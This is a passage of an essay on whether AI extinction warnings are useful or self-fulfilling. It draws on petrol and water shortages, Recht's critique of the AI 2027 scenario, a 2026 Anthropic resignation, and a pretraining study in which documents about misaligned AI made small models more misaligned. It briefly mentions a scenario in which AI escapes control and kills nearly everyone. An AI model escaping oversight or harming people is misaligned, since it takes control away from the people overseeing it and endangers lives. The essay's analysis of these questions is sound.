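Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign even if it doesn't distract anyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they know the practical problem well but have a professional interest in the answer.

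### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People who believe a forecast may prevent the outcome it predicts. In January 2018 Cape Town announced that it would probably have to turn off most household taps in April, on what it called Day Zero. By March the city was using less than half as much water as it had three years earlier. It postponed Day Zero several times and never turned off the taps. The announcement was only part of the reason the taps stayed on. The city had also imposed strict limits on water use and higher charges, and farmers had released water from their own dams. Meanwhile, some residents were emptying shops of bottled water.

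Hoarding like that can make a forecast of shortage come true. In September 2021 news spread in Britain that BP had closed a few petrol stations because it was short of lorry drivers. Refineries had plenty of fuel, but motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and within days a trade association reported that about two-thirds of its members' stations had run dry. There would probably have been enough petrol if motorists hadn't expected a shortage.

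Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose an accident has a 40 percent chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that announcing a probability *p* leads people to take precautions that reduce the true probability to

*f*(*p*) = 0.4 − 0.5*p*

Announcing a 40 percent chance would reduce the actual chance to 20 percent, but a forecast of about 27 percent would be right, because *f*(0.27) is also about 0.27. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the reaction changes smoothly with the announcement. A petrol shortage can have two self-consistent forecasts, since "there will be a shortage" and "there will be no shortage" may each come true if enough people believe it.

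But the self-consistent figure is of little use to someone who wants to prevent an accident. It is more useful to say that the chance is 40 percent if nobody acts, which is roughly the form that *The Limits to Growth* took. When people do act, though, it is hard to prove that the warning was needed. Palladium argues that industry in its normal operation was able to solve the pollution problems of the 1970s, but also says that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law. If public alarm helped to pass those laws, the people who raised it deserve some credit for the cleaner rivers.

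Warnings about AI have had both kinds of effect. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the British government held an international summit on AI safety and set up the body now called AISI. *They're playing with our lives* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that industry leaders have since urged a coordinated slowdown and that legislators have proposed suspending AI progress until there is federal oversight. It also reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks.

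Warnings have also helped start the companies that people now warn about. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Several of OpenAI's founders had said publicly that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and they wanted careful people to build it first. In 2021 some OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. Large technology companies were working on AI anyway, so the warnings probably brought the race forward rather than creating it, though nobody can say by how much.

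Warnings about AI can also be self-fulfilling in a way that warnings about resources cannot, because language models learn from text, including text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on varying amounts of writing about how AI behaves. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

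The models were small by current standards, and the team deliberately added large amounts of these documents, so the experiment doesn't show that essays about AI takeover have made any commercial model dangerous. The results also suggest that people don't need to stop publishing warnings, because developers who are worried about them can add more text about AI that behaves well.

### Recht's "design documents"

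In *The Doom Franchise*, written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) places AI forecasts in a line that begins with Ehrlich, who did his calculations on the back of an envelope. The World3 model then presented the same fears with charts and numbers. Climate activists, with whom Recht has more sympathy, use models that need supercomputers. People who fear AI now say that its intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if this continues. In each case, he writes, the people giving the warnings point to the predictions that came true and pass over the ones that didn't.

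His objection is partly political. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, calls such forecasts "technologies of hubris" because they put numbers on uncertainty and so make it seem controllable. A decision that affects everyone then becomes a technical matter, and people without the right expertise lose their say. Recht also cites the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more research rarely ends a political dispute. Scientists who want to disagree can always find new uncertainties to study, until politicians decide without the science.

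Recht then separates AI from the earlier cases. Scientists study a world they don't control, but engineers with enough money and authority can make the world match their plans. On his account, *AI 2027* draws on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so its predictions are the performance targets of companies receiving trillions of dollars. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts" and thinks people should fear the desires behind them.

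*AI 2027* lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, and its introduction cites predictions by the heads of three AI companies that AGI would arrive within five years. Industry forecasts have become targets before. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and by the 1990s chipmakers were writing shared roadmaps to keep a slower version of that trend going.

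But a plan can also be good evidence for a forecast. Someone who sees an architect's drawings, a building permit and a bank loan has more reason to expect a tower, even though the tower isn't inevitable. Similarly, the scenario's capability milestones are more believable if AI companies intend to automate their own research and have the money to try. The grading shows that intentions are not enough, because progress has been slower than the scenario described.

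The contrast with 1972 is also less sharp than Recht suggests, because growth was a target then too. In 1961 the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set a goal of growing their combined economy by 50 percent by 1970. That plan did not include pollution, just as nobody's performance targets include the scenario's race ending, in which AI escapes control and kills nearly everyone.

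Recht disagrees. He writes that technologists want a machine god that will rule the Earth by killing people or keeping them as pets. A few people in the field do welcome the idea of AI succeeding humanity, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has publicly argued for it. But Recht gives no evidence that his description fits whole companies, and it is hard to reconcile with the money those companies spend on trying to make their models obey.

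This weakens his political point less than his point about forecasting. The *AI 2027* team published its code, invited people to debate the scenario and offered prizes for rival ones, which is more open than Jasanoff's description suggests. But an argument about whether a doubling time should be four months or five is open mainly to specialists. It can also crowd out the question of whether companies should build such systems at all, which anyone may answer.

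### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon raised that question on September 8, 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

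Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that the researcher considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Recht agrees with him on that, but treats the forecasts as a symptom of what technologists want, whereas the researcher thinks the danger is real.

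Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic when others had said the same things for years. He complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that a technology's makers must know best. He thinks the AI industry has been setting the terms of debate. It draws on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivates a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and it now seems to believe the myth itself. He cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news coverage was constructing expertise. Ball thinks the proper answer to Coxon is to challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

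Other sceptics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and since he was leaving the industry, he had little to gain from its sales. A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone also invites the kind of law that Sanders proposed. Still, fear can help sell a product that seems safer than its rivals. In the 1880s Thomas Edison publicised the dangers of alternating current while selling direct current. Anthropic's reputation as the careful company is worth more if customers think AI is dangerous, even if everyone there were sincere.

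Sincerity is easier to establish than expertise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so.

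Ball's criticism is strong against the percentage, because building language models teaches people little about how governments, armies or voters would respond to a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who chooses to work on AI is another reason to doubt the figure. The criticism is much weaker against the admission that there is no plan. Hubinger runs part of the work that would produce one, the admission embarrasses his employer, and a reader can take it seriously without accepting any estimate of doom.

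The belief that a competitor would move faster is itself a forecast, and may be self-fulfilling. Every researcher who stays for that reason helps their own company move faster, which gives researchers at other companies the same reason to stay.
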